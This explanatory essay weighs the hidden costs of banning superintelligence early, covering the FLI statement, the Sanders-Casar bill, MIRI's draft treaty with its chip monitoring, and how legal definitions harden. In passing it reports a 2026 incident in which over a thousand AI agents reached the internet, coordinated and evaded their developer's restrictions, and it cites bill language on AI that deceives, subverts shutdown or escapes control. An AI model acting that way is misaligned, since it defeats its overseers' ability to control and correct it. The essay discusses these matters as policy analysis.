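# The hidden costs of banning superintelligence before anyone can build it

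## The proposed bans and the claim that they cost nothing

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion. It would surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that would equal human reasoning. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, September 2026) still described both as theoretical. Many leading AI companies nevertheless say that they want to build superintelligence within the coming decade. Their critics fear outcomes from mass unemployment to human extinction, and some want governments to ban the technology before anyone has it. When others object that this is premature, supporters of an early ban reply that banning something nobody can build costs nothing.

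### The statement and the bill

The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. Its core sentence asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists have reached a broad consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. This is a conditional prohibition, a ban that governments are to lift once stated conditions hold. The sentence leaves open who would judge that a consensus exists, and it names no law, agency or country.

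The institute has collected 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) noted the unusual mix of signatories, including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Five Nobel laureates signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Support has since spread beyond the United States. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British Defence Secretary argues that superintelligence is an even greater danger than the nuclear one he dealt with in office.

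This was the institute's second such letter. The first, in March 2023, asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI as thezvi, declined to sign the first letter but signed the second. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he explains that the 2025 text, unlike the earlier letter, does not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI. However, the ban it asks for has no end date.

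Eleven months later, on 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* lists both bill numbers and the committees that received them: Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the Senate, and Oversight and Government Reform in the House. The bill would outlaw superintelligence, which it defines more loosely than the institute does, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Unlike the pause, the ban has no stated condition for lifting it, so it would be permanent unless a later Congress undid it.

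Neither chamber has acted on the bill. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by 2 December the Senate bill had not moved since it went to committee. That day Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, which has no legal effect because only the president can declare one. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and he plans to reintroduce his when the new one meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, so his position will be better than it was in September, when *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill long odds in a Republican Congress. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes the idea as gaining ground among rising progressives and names Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, as a backer of similar proposals.

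The bill still looks unlikely to pass soon. It went to the Commerce Committee, but the committee that Sanders is about to lead handles health, education and labour. President Trump opposes mandatory controls on AI and could veto the bill, and its supporters would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Not all the groups that worry about superintelligence want the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that he favoured "a more measured approach".

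### The argument and its arithmetic

Some argue that we lose nothing by banning superintelligence. If somebody can build it, the ban protects us, and if nobody can, the ban forbids only what no one was going to do anyway. This is a reconstruction of the argument in its simplest form. The writers who come closest to making it all qualify it in ways that matter.

Let p be the probability that somebody could build superintelligence while the ban is in force, and let B be the harm that the ban would then avert. Let F be the ban's fixed cost, meaning the monitoring, compliance and lost lawful work that it causes whether or not superintelligence is possible. The expected value of the ban is pB − F. The claim that the ban costs nothing assumes that F is zero.

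If the fixed cost F is zero, the ban's expected net benefit cannot be negative for any value of p, so a legislator can vote for the ban without any opinion on the prospects of superintelligence. If F is more than zero, the ban is worthwhile only when p is greater than F/B, where B is the harm averted. If F is a thousandth of B, for example, p has to exceed 0.1 per cent.

People who expect extinction set B so high that a ban is worthwhile to them at almost any p, even if F is above zero. For people who put p at zero, any F above zero makes the ban a net loss. The claim that F is zero therefore matters most for people who doubt that superintelligence is coming, and they are the audience its advocates have in mind.

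Critics also dispute the other half of the dilemma. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken national security without making the United States safer. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose objections thezvi sets out at length, expects that any ban strong enough to work would need a global body with essentially unchecked power, which he thinks would be worse than the danger the ban was meant to prevent. If they are right, B is small or negative.

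### Who makes it, and how strongly

Mowshowitz comes closest to making this claim. He points out that the statement's loudest critics are also convinced that nobody will build superintelligence in the next few years. If they are right, he argues, any reasonable implementation "would not pause or substantially impact AI development" during those years. He has in mind Sriram Krishnan, who called the statement a "Stop AI" letter while doubting that even AGI will arrive soon.

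That is a weaker claim than "it costs nothing". It covers only a few years, allows some impact as long as it isn't substantial, and depends on an implementation that Mowshowitz would call reasonable, by which he means a rule against any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence.

The last of these matters most. Under such a rule, a regulator will have to estimate the chance. If the sceptics are right but the regulator disagrees, the rule will stop projects that were never going to produce superintelligence. The regulator's belief about what a company might build will, at least until much later, determine whether the rule binds that company, even if the belief is wrong.

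Ball's complaint is close to this one. He told Scott Alexander, another blogger who defended the statement, that he would have kept quiet if it had simply said that we should never build superintelligence. He was troubled by the clause that makes the ban last until there is proof of safety, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was surprised, because he supposed the organisers had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would really have stayed silent. If Ball is right about himself, though, a conditional ban worries some opponents more than a permanent one would, even though it looks friendlier.

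Alexander makes his own version of this claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Plan A is a scenario by Kokotajlo's group in which the United States and China negotiate a slowdown. They agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit, and then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. The scenario ends in superintelligence around 2040. Alexander writes that if AI is only going to bring a few clever innovations in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other".

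The sentence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, where he calls preventing technological progress historically one of the worst bets a society can make and says that even small doses of it bring preventable poverty and death. A more charitable reading is that the agreement costs nothing if progress is slow, because nobody would sign it. In the scenario, governments act only after a run of alarming incidents convinces them that events are slipping out of control, and slow progress would not produce those incidents. One self-described sceptic among the readers of Astral Codex Ten was "basically fine" with the plan for this reason. A ban enacted in 2027 would have no such trigger, so it would bind people even if progress turned out to be slow.

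Other readers rejected the sentence. One said that a slowdown would also delay clever innovations, and so make the world worse for no reason. Another said that if AI had been slowed ten years ago, we would not have AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A third replied that AlphaFold is narrow AI, and that fear of superintelligence is no reason to slow such tools. The response was that AlphaFold runs on neural networks and would hardly have escaped a slowdown. Nobody in the exchange could settle this, because the answer depends on how carefully a hypothetical law would have defined what it restricted. One reader raised a more developed objection by quoting *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that measures to keep powerful AI in few hands may help contain a superintelligence, but may make matters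 worse by concentrating the market if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

The people who want the strictest ban do not claim that it would have no downsides. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* holds that superintelligence would kill everyone, come close in places. On the book's website, they write in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that a ban "doesn’t need to affect the average person" and could leave today's chatbots alone. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* they call the added state power "a drop in the bucket", but on the same page they deny that banning a technology is "no big deal". They argue that superintelligence clears any reasonable bar for state intervention. In *Why a research ban?* they explain that they also want to restrict research into more efficient AI algorithms, which people are doing now.

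Sanders made the politician's version of this argument in his December speech. He allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced and that AI might proceed safely, then said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He was defending a ban as a precaution, but precautions have downsides, and he did not say how large he thought they were.

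### Impossible, distant or unknown

"Nobody can build it" can mean three different things, and the dilemma fares differently under each.

It can mean that no amount of computing power or ingenuity will ever produce superintelligence. In that case a ban has nothing to prevent, and any costs it has are waste for as long as the law is in force.

Superintelligence may be possible but distant, say forty years off. A ban would then matter eventually, but for four decades it would impose its fixed cost without any benefit. The alternative to banning now would be to ban later, and the dilemma doesn't address that choice because it compares a ban only with no ban at all. An advocate of banning now would have to show that a later ban would be harder to pass or would come too late.

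It can also mean that nobody has built superintelligence yet and nobody knows how close anyone is. In that case, either somebody can build it or nobody can, but officials can't act on that distinction because they don't know which is true. An outcome ban, which forbids only the finished system, would be of little use to a regulator who might not recognise the system until it was running. The natural remedy is a precursor ban, which forbids steps that are thought to lead to superintelligence, such as very large training runs, and companies take those steps today.

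The last of these is the usual case, and the events of 2026 show why. AI systems quickly became more capable and caused more trouble. In July, Alexander credited Kokotajlo's group with foreseeing that AI agents would rapidly take over programming early in the year. OpenAI released its newest model, Astra, on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his bill, as Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, focuses on a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders's office supports a ban and chose its examples to alarm. Still, Castro's assurance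 of December 2025 that current systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" is harder to accept after that summer.

None of this amounts to superintelligence, and the economy gave little sign that it was near. A sceptical reader of Astral Codex Ten put American growth in July 2026 at 2.1 per cent a year and unemployment at 4.2 per cent, and saw AI mainly as a productivity tool for office workers. He promised to support international limits if AI pushed growth above 10 per cent or unemployment above 20 per cent, or if an agent broke out of its confinement, disobeyed its training and secretly copied itself onto other machines. The OpenAI agents did break out of their confinement, but the office's account contains nothing about secret copying. People could disagree in good faith about whether the July incident met his conditions.

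Expectations differ just as widely. Alexander takes seriously the possibility of an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI companies speak of the coming decade. Narayanan and Kapoor's followers expect much slower change, and Krishnan does not expect even AGI any time soon. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a sceptic points to the constant supply of entertainment about robots running amok, but still wants the government to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. These are judgments by people with positions to defend, not measurements. But a legislator who consulted all of them would find values of p ranging from close to zero to better than even within ten years, and no agreed way to choose among them.

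That leaves F. Some of it may be visible from the first day, in whatever work the ban restricts. Four other costs are harder to see. Legislators may fix a definition of superintelligence before one exists, and the definition may be very hard to change once courts and companies have adapted to it, which is known as lock-in. They may design an agency around a danger they have had to guess at. They may lose option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more, along with some of the chances to learn more. And the ban may have a lulling effect, in which officials and the public trust the law too much and take less care than they would without it.

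## What a ban restricts while its target does not exist

The most obvious cost is the work a ban stops from the day it takes effect, which depends on what the ban forbids. An outcome ban, which forbids only superintelligence itself, lets companies carry on much as before for as long as nobody can build it. But the regulator can act only once the system exists, and by then it may be too late to switch it off.

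The American bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, ran into this problem in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It gives their proposed agency the job of supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The same page defines superintelligence to include any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. If the ban failed, federal officials would have to destroy a machine that was by definition able to overthrow them. They might succeed if the system were still confined to a laboratory and somebody had noticed what it could do.

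An outcome ban would still have some effect before anyone can build superintelligence. Most companies obey the law, and a firm that had told its investors it was going to build superintelligence would have to change its plans, or at least what it tells investors. The bill also punishes attempts, but an attempt is hard to prove when the company can say it was only training a better programming assistant. The company may even believe this, since nobody can reliably predict what a training run will produce.

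A precursor ban avoids the difficulty because regulators can count chips and stop a training run halfway through. However, it also stops ordinary work that depends on the same steps, whether or not that work would have led to superintelligence. Two detailed proposals rely mainly on precursor bans: the Sanders-Casar bill and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work.

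### The Sanders-Casar bill

Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause work on any AI system that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a rough measure of the computing used. According to The Standard, until the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not deploy systems they had not yet released. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further, usually to adapt it to a particular task.

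The pause would stop much more than the race to build bigger models. Some companies publish their models' parameters so that others can adapt them. If one of those models was above the threshold, a firm fine-tuning it to read insurance claims would have to stop, even though that work doesn't advance superintelligence. A strict reading would also prevent a company from retraining a chatbot that had started to give dangerous advice. The sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. But engineers remove a capability by modifying the system, which the pause would restrict, and the department would still be hiring the staff to supervise that work.

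The pause has no fixed length. It would end when the department was ready, so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause without a vote in Congress by leaving its posts empty. After the pause, some of the restrictions would continue in another form. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and approval before deploying them. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development began. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

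The other precursor rule has no computing threshold and applies to what a system can do. The bill, as quoted by Del Schlangen in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), uses the term "superintelligence precursor characteristic" for any feature of a system that might open the way to superintelligence, and it names six of them. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, deceive humans, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modify the system's own functions. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

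Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading AI companies are developing today. His article is an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, but his best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors. In their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they say that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar also promises there that the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. If the sponsors are right about what today's models can do, the bill would ban some of them.

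Tom's Guide reassures users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is true of the pause, which leaves released systems in use, but it may not be true of the ban on precursors, because a company that kept a forbidden model on its servers would possess it. Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A small program that reads X-rays would probably be safe. The large general models that doctors, programmers and students use are at much greater risk, because any of them can write a convincing lie if asked. Officials could read "deceive humans" more narrowly, but companies would have to plan without knowing whether they will.

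In November Casar proposed starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. It would leave most of the industry's products alone, and he thought it might attract Republicans. But even with that single target, a rule against AI that helps build AI would restrict something that already makes a measurable difference to how companies work. The day before Casar called for the bill, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

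Some people whose work the bill would stop support it. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Stopping their work would still be a loss, but their support suggests that some of the people who know that work best think the bill is worth that loss.

### Why firms would stay well inside the line

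Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty its sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. They could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

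When a rule is vague, heavy penalties can deter legal activity as well as illegal activity. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), by the legal scholar Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee, sets out the theory. A firm that does not know exactly where a court will draw the line can lower its chance of punishment by being more cautious, but it gives up some profit. If the uncertainty is modest, a little extra caution lowers that chance a great deal, so the firm does less than the law allows. Heavier penalties make it more cautious still.

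Suppose a company worth $10 billion is considering a project that would earn it $50 million. Its lawyers think there is a 2 per cent chance that a court will find a precursor characteristic in the resulting system and dissolve the company. The expected loss is $200 million, so the company drops a project that is 98 per cent likely to be lawful. It would go ahead only if the lawyers put the chance below half a per cent. The managers may be even more cautious, because they could go to prison and would receive only a small part of the profit.

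Craswell and Calfee also showed that uncertainty can have the opposite effect. If a firm has no idea what the law forbids, extra caution does little to protect it, and it may take the risk. A low chance of being caught has a similar effect, so some AI companies might ignore the precursor rule while the new department is short of staff. With dissolution as the punishment, I would not expect many established firms to take that risk. A small firm with little to lose is more likely to, so the bill could restrain careful companies more than careless ones.

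The recklessness standard offers some protection. In criminal law, people are usually reckless only if they know of a serious risk and disregard it, so developers who were unaware of a danger should not go to prison. But companies learn of such risks mainly by testing their own models for dangerous capabilities. A company that tested for deception and found signs of it could no longer claim that it didn't know. Some firms might therefore test less, unless prosecutors treated a failure to test as reckless too.

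People disagree about whether superintelligence is close, and so about whether this extra caution is worthwhile. If it is close, the caution provides a safety margin that advocates of a ban will welcome. If superintelligence is impossible, the caution only adds to the lost work. The text of the law does not mention this additional loss, so estimating F by listing what the bill forbids would give too low a figure.

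### The draft international agreement

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), goes further. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. The halt would come even before AGI, because an AGI that could automate AI research might quickly produce a superintelligence.

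The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Two models released in 2025, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The bill's pause would not cover them because both are below its threshold. Under the treaty, people could keep using them, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The treaty's thresholds are deliberately low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities.

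To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university or hospital could afford. A laboratory that used 20 of them to model proteins would have to move them to a monitored site or give some up, even if it never trained a language model. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips by checking supply chains and electricity use, inspecting sites and listening to whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

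The draft would also restrict research, because limits on computing power alone would not hold as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. They fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that nobody could or should monitor them all. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start.

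The coalition would therefore prohibit research that advances frontier AI or undermines the monitoring. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people probably have the skills for this work, so governments could check compliance largely through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods that the inspectors had approved. This would stop people from trying a new idea even on a model that was in no danger of becoming superintelligent, because any new method would be suspect.

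In their draft, Scher and colleagues accept that a ban would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the United States' technological lead. They also acknowledge that inspections might leak sensitive information and that authoritarian governments might abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, though they argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would make tyranny more likely. Restricting research is "normally a bad idea", they write, and they hope for negligible damage outside AI but concede that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. They accept these drawbacks because they think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable.

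### A worked example

To put numbers into the break-even test from the previous section, let q be the chance that anyone can ever build superintelligence, and A the harm that a ban avoids if someone can. The ban is worth having when qA is greater than F. Unlike the earlier p, q has no time limit, so it is at least as large as p, and using it favors the ban.

Suppose that for a precursor ban A is 120 and F is 6, in arbitrary units. The break-even value of q is then 6 divided by 120, or 5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. An outcome ban would cost less but prevent less harm, so suppose that it costs 0.5 and avoids a tenth as much harm, or 12.

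| Chance that anyone can ever build it (q) | Net value of the precursor ban (120q − 6) | Net value of the outcome ban (12q − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6 | −0.5 |
| 1% | −4.8 | −0.38 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 54 | 5.5 |

When q is 50 per cent, the precursor ban's fixed cost is a tenth of its expected benefit and makes little difference to the decision. When q is 1 per cent, the cost is five times the benefit. When q is zero, the ban has a cost and no benefit, yet this is the case in which people call it free. The outcome ban is closer to free when q is zero, but it does little good when q is high.

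The example counts F once, but a real ban would add to it every year. If F grows by 0.6 a year, it reaches 6 after ten years and 24 after forty, and the break-even value of q rises from 5 per cent at ten years to 20 per cent at forty. This matters for a permanent ban, and for a treaty that may last decades.

Even if superintelligence is impossible, a ban on huge training runs can be costly, because a model far from superintelligent can still be worth building if it writes good software or helps to find new drugs. Companies would still want to train such models, and the ban would stop them. A supporter of the ban could object that F and q are connected, since if superintelligence is impossible, perhaps AI will soon stop improving and companies will lose interest in huge training runs. That would make the ban free only if large models also turned out to be of little use.

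### The dispute over mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently had a similar argument about an organism that nobody can make. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*. They warned that our immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants.

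"Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. It still recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, that institutions not permit research with that goal, and that funders refuse to pay for it. Adamala, a co-author, had worked towards a mirror cell and gave it up, so the proposal affected her own research.

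Mirror molecules are much less frightening than mirror organisms. Chemists already make short mirror proteins and strands of mirror DNA and RNA. The body's enzymes break these down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Adamala and her colleagues did not want to stop this work, but others feared that restrictions would spread to it. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose group has made mirror versions of several enzymes, argued in Nature in 2025 that the distant prospect of a mirror organism should not halt research on mirror molecules.

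The hardest case is the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce long mirror proteins cheaply, which drug developers want, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to a mirror cell. Scientists debated where to draw the line at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. At the start of 2026, scientists still hadn't agreed on whether the ribosome should be off limits.

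Even when a large group of leading scientists proposed a ban on mirror cells, which they believed were ten years away, the proposal raised the question of what else it would stop. It has probably held back little other work, because chemists can make short mirror drugs without mirror cells and no company depends on mirror cells for its income. In AI, the useful product and the forbidden step are often the same thing. A model that can write software for a bank can also write software for training the next model, and a rule that allows only the first use has to control what people do with the model once they have it.

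### Can a ban be narrow?

Yudkowsky and Soares, who would leave today's chatbots alone, reply that a ban on superintelligence can be narrow, with exemptions for specialised AI and better verification so that inspectors interfere less with harmless work. MIRI's draft explicitly exempts applications such as self-driving cars. It also calls for governments to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that show whether a chip is training a new model or only running an existing one. With that information, inspectors could permit more uses and make fewer visits.

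Exemptions are a good reply to the charge that a ban would end AI, but a weaker defence of the claim that a ban would have no drawbacks. Someone has to decide whether a project qualifies, and a company may not want to describe its unreleased product to a committee of governments. Exemptions are also the part of a ban that its strongest supporters are most willing to give up. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in March 2023 that he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, but would drop the exemption immediately if it complicated matters.

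Better verification would help more, but much of it does not exist yet. Governments would have to develop the mechanisms and install them on millions of chips, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access in the meantime. The treaty would therefore be most intrusive in its first years, when, if the sceptics are right, nobody could build superintelligence anyway.

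## How early definitions harden into law

Any ban has to describe what it forbids. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so legislators who ban it now have to guess which features will identify one. A wrong guess would do little harm if Congress could correct it as soon as people knew better, but legal definitions can stay in force for decades after the knowledge behind them is outdated.

### From draft wording to settled law

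Legislators rarely write definitions from scratch. A congressional aide who needs to define AI can write a new definition and defend every word of it, or copy one of two that Congress has already accepted. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019 lists five kinds of system that count as AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI in a single sentence, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set.

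Members of Congress are still copying both definitions. The 2020 one reappears in a House bill to suspend certain state AI laws, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), according to the text on congress.wiki. It also reappears in a Senate bill, S. 3952, which is on GovInfo, the government's online document library. The older list, which Congress wrote in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, reappears in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft that Representative Jay Obernolte's office published in June. The draft repeats four of the list's five items almost word for word. It omits the fifth, which covers systems designed to act rationally, including software agents that perceive, plan and act to achieve goals, though such agents probably still qualify under another item.

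Copying makes a definition harder to correct. The 2020 American statute took its definition of AI almost word for word from one published in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 2023 the OECD revised its version, partly to include systems that generate content, which is what most people now use AI for. The American statute still has the 2019 wording.

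Amending the statute's definition would not necessarily change other laws that refer to it. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a law that refers to a specific section of another law normally adopts that section as it stood when the referring law was enacted, without later amendments. Congress might have to amend each referring law separately.

The White House has run into the same difficulty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". As Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains, the order could not change statutes, which only Congress can amend. It instead directs the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition and consider matching amendments to existing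 laws, possibly including the 2020 act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws behind AI research at several agencies.

Once a definition is in law, lawyers write it into contracts, agencies hire staff to apply it, and companies plan their products around it. Where the law sets a numerical threshold, some firms stay just below it. Many duties in French labour law begin at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that far more French firms had 49 employees than 50. Firms that have settled below a threshold have a reason to oppose lowering it, while those that have already paid to comply may not want it raised, because that would help their smaller competitors.

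Once a definition is law, changing it takes a new majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes out of 100 in the Senate, and the president's signature. Congress would probably pass a ban on superintelligence soon after some alarming event, but it would have to revise the ban when the public was paying less attention.

### Three definitions of superintelligence

The table compares the definitions in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Sanders-Casar bill, and S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The Sanders-Casar definition has two rows because it changed during drafting.

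| Definition | How well the system must perform | Over what range | Could a system of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | As well as humans, or easily modified to do so | A broad range of domains or tasks | Quite possibly |
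| Sanders-Casar bill, as introduced on 23 September 2026 | Better than humans | Most domains or tasks | Arguable |
| S. 2938 | Better than humans, and able to run autonomously for long periods and perhaps modify itself to escape control | "Across domains" | Probably not |

Under the statement's definition, a single person who still outperforms a system at one important kind of thinking is nearly enough to exclude that system. No system comes close to meeting the definition. A ban based on it also shares the weakness of any outcome ban, which is that it applies very late.

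In the September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar set a far lower bar by including any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans over a broad range of tasks. That would include AGI. According to Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. He was promoting a product, and others would dispute the claim, but a prosecutor could have used his statement as evidence at trial.

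By 23 September the sponsors had dropped "match". Their press release for the introduced bill, as reprinted by Orlando Advocate, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text in nearly the same way, as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only equalled people would no longer count as superintelligence. The sponsors made this large change to a proposed criminal law by editing a few words, but once a bill has passed, the same edit takes another act of Congress.

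The meanings of "human" and "most domains" are unclear in the new wording. If the comparison is with an average adult, and the domains are school and university subjects, then today's leading chatbots arguably qualify, because the average adult knows little organic chemistry or Roman law. If the comparison is with experts, and the domains include running a project for six months or learning an unfamiliar job, they don't qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, compared models with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. GPT-5 scored under 60 per cent, and its results varied so much between areas that a different choice of areas would have produced a different score.

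A judge might refuse to enforce wording this loose. The Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law as too vague. A company that challenged the law in court might win, or judges might interpret it more narrowly, and either way the sponsors would lose control over what it banned.

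The introduced bill also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks. This wording is less likely to catch a harmless product, but nobody can safely test in full for the capability it describes.

S. 2938 is narrower than the Sanders-Casar bill. Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, lists its conditions as long-term autonomous operation, superhuman performance across domains, and potential self-modification to get round human control. A system would have to meet all three, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill requires only superior performance or the power to disempower humanity. Some recent systems work unsupervised for long periods, and others have evaded restrictions, but superhuman performance across domains is still in doubt.

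Guessing at a definition is much less risky in S. 2938, however, because the bill does not ban superintelligence. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and advise Congress on the risk of superintelligence, so a poor definition would lead to a poor report but not to prison sentences.

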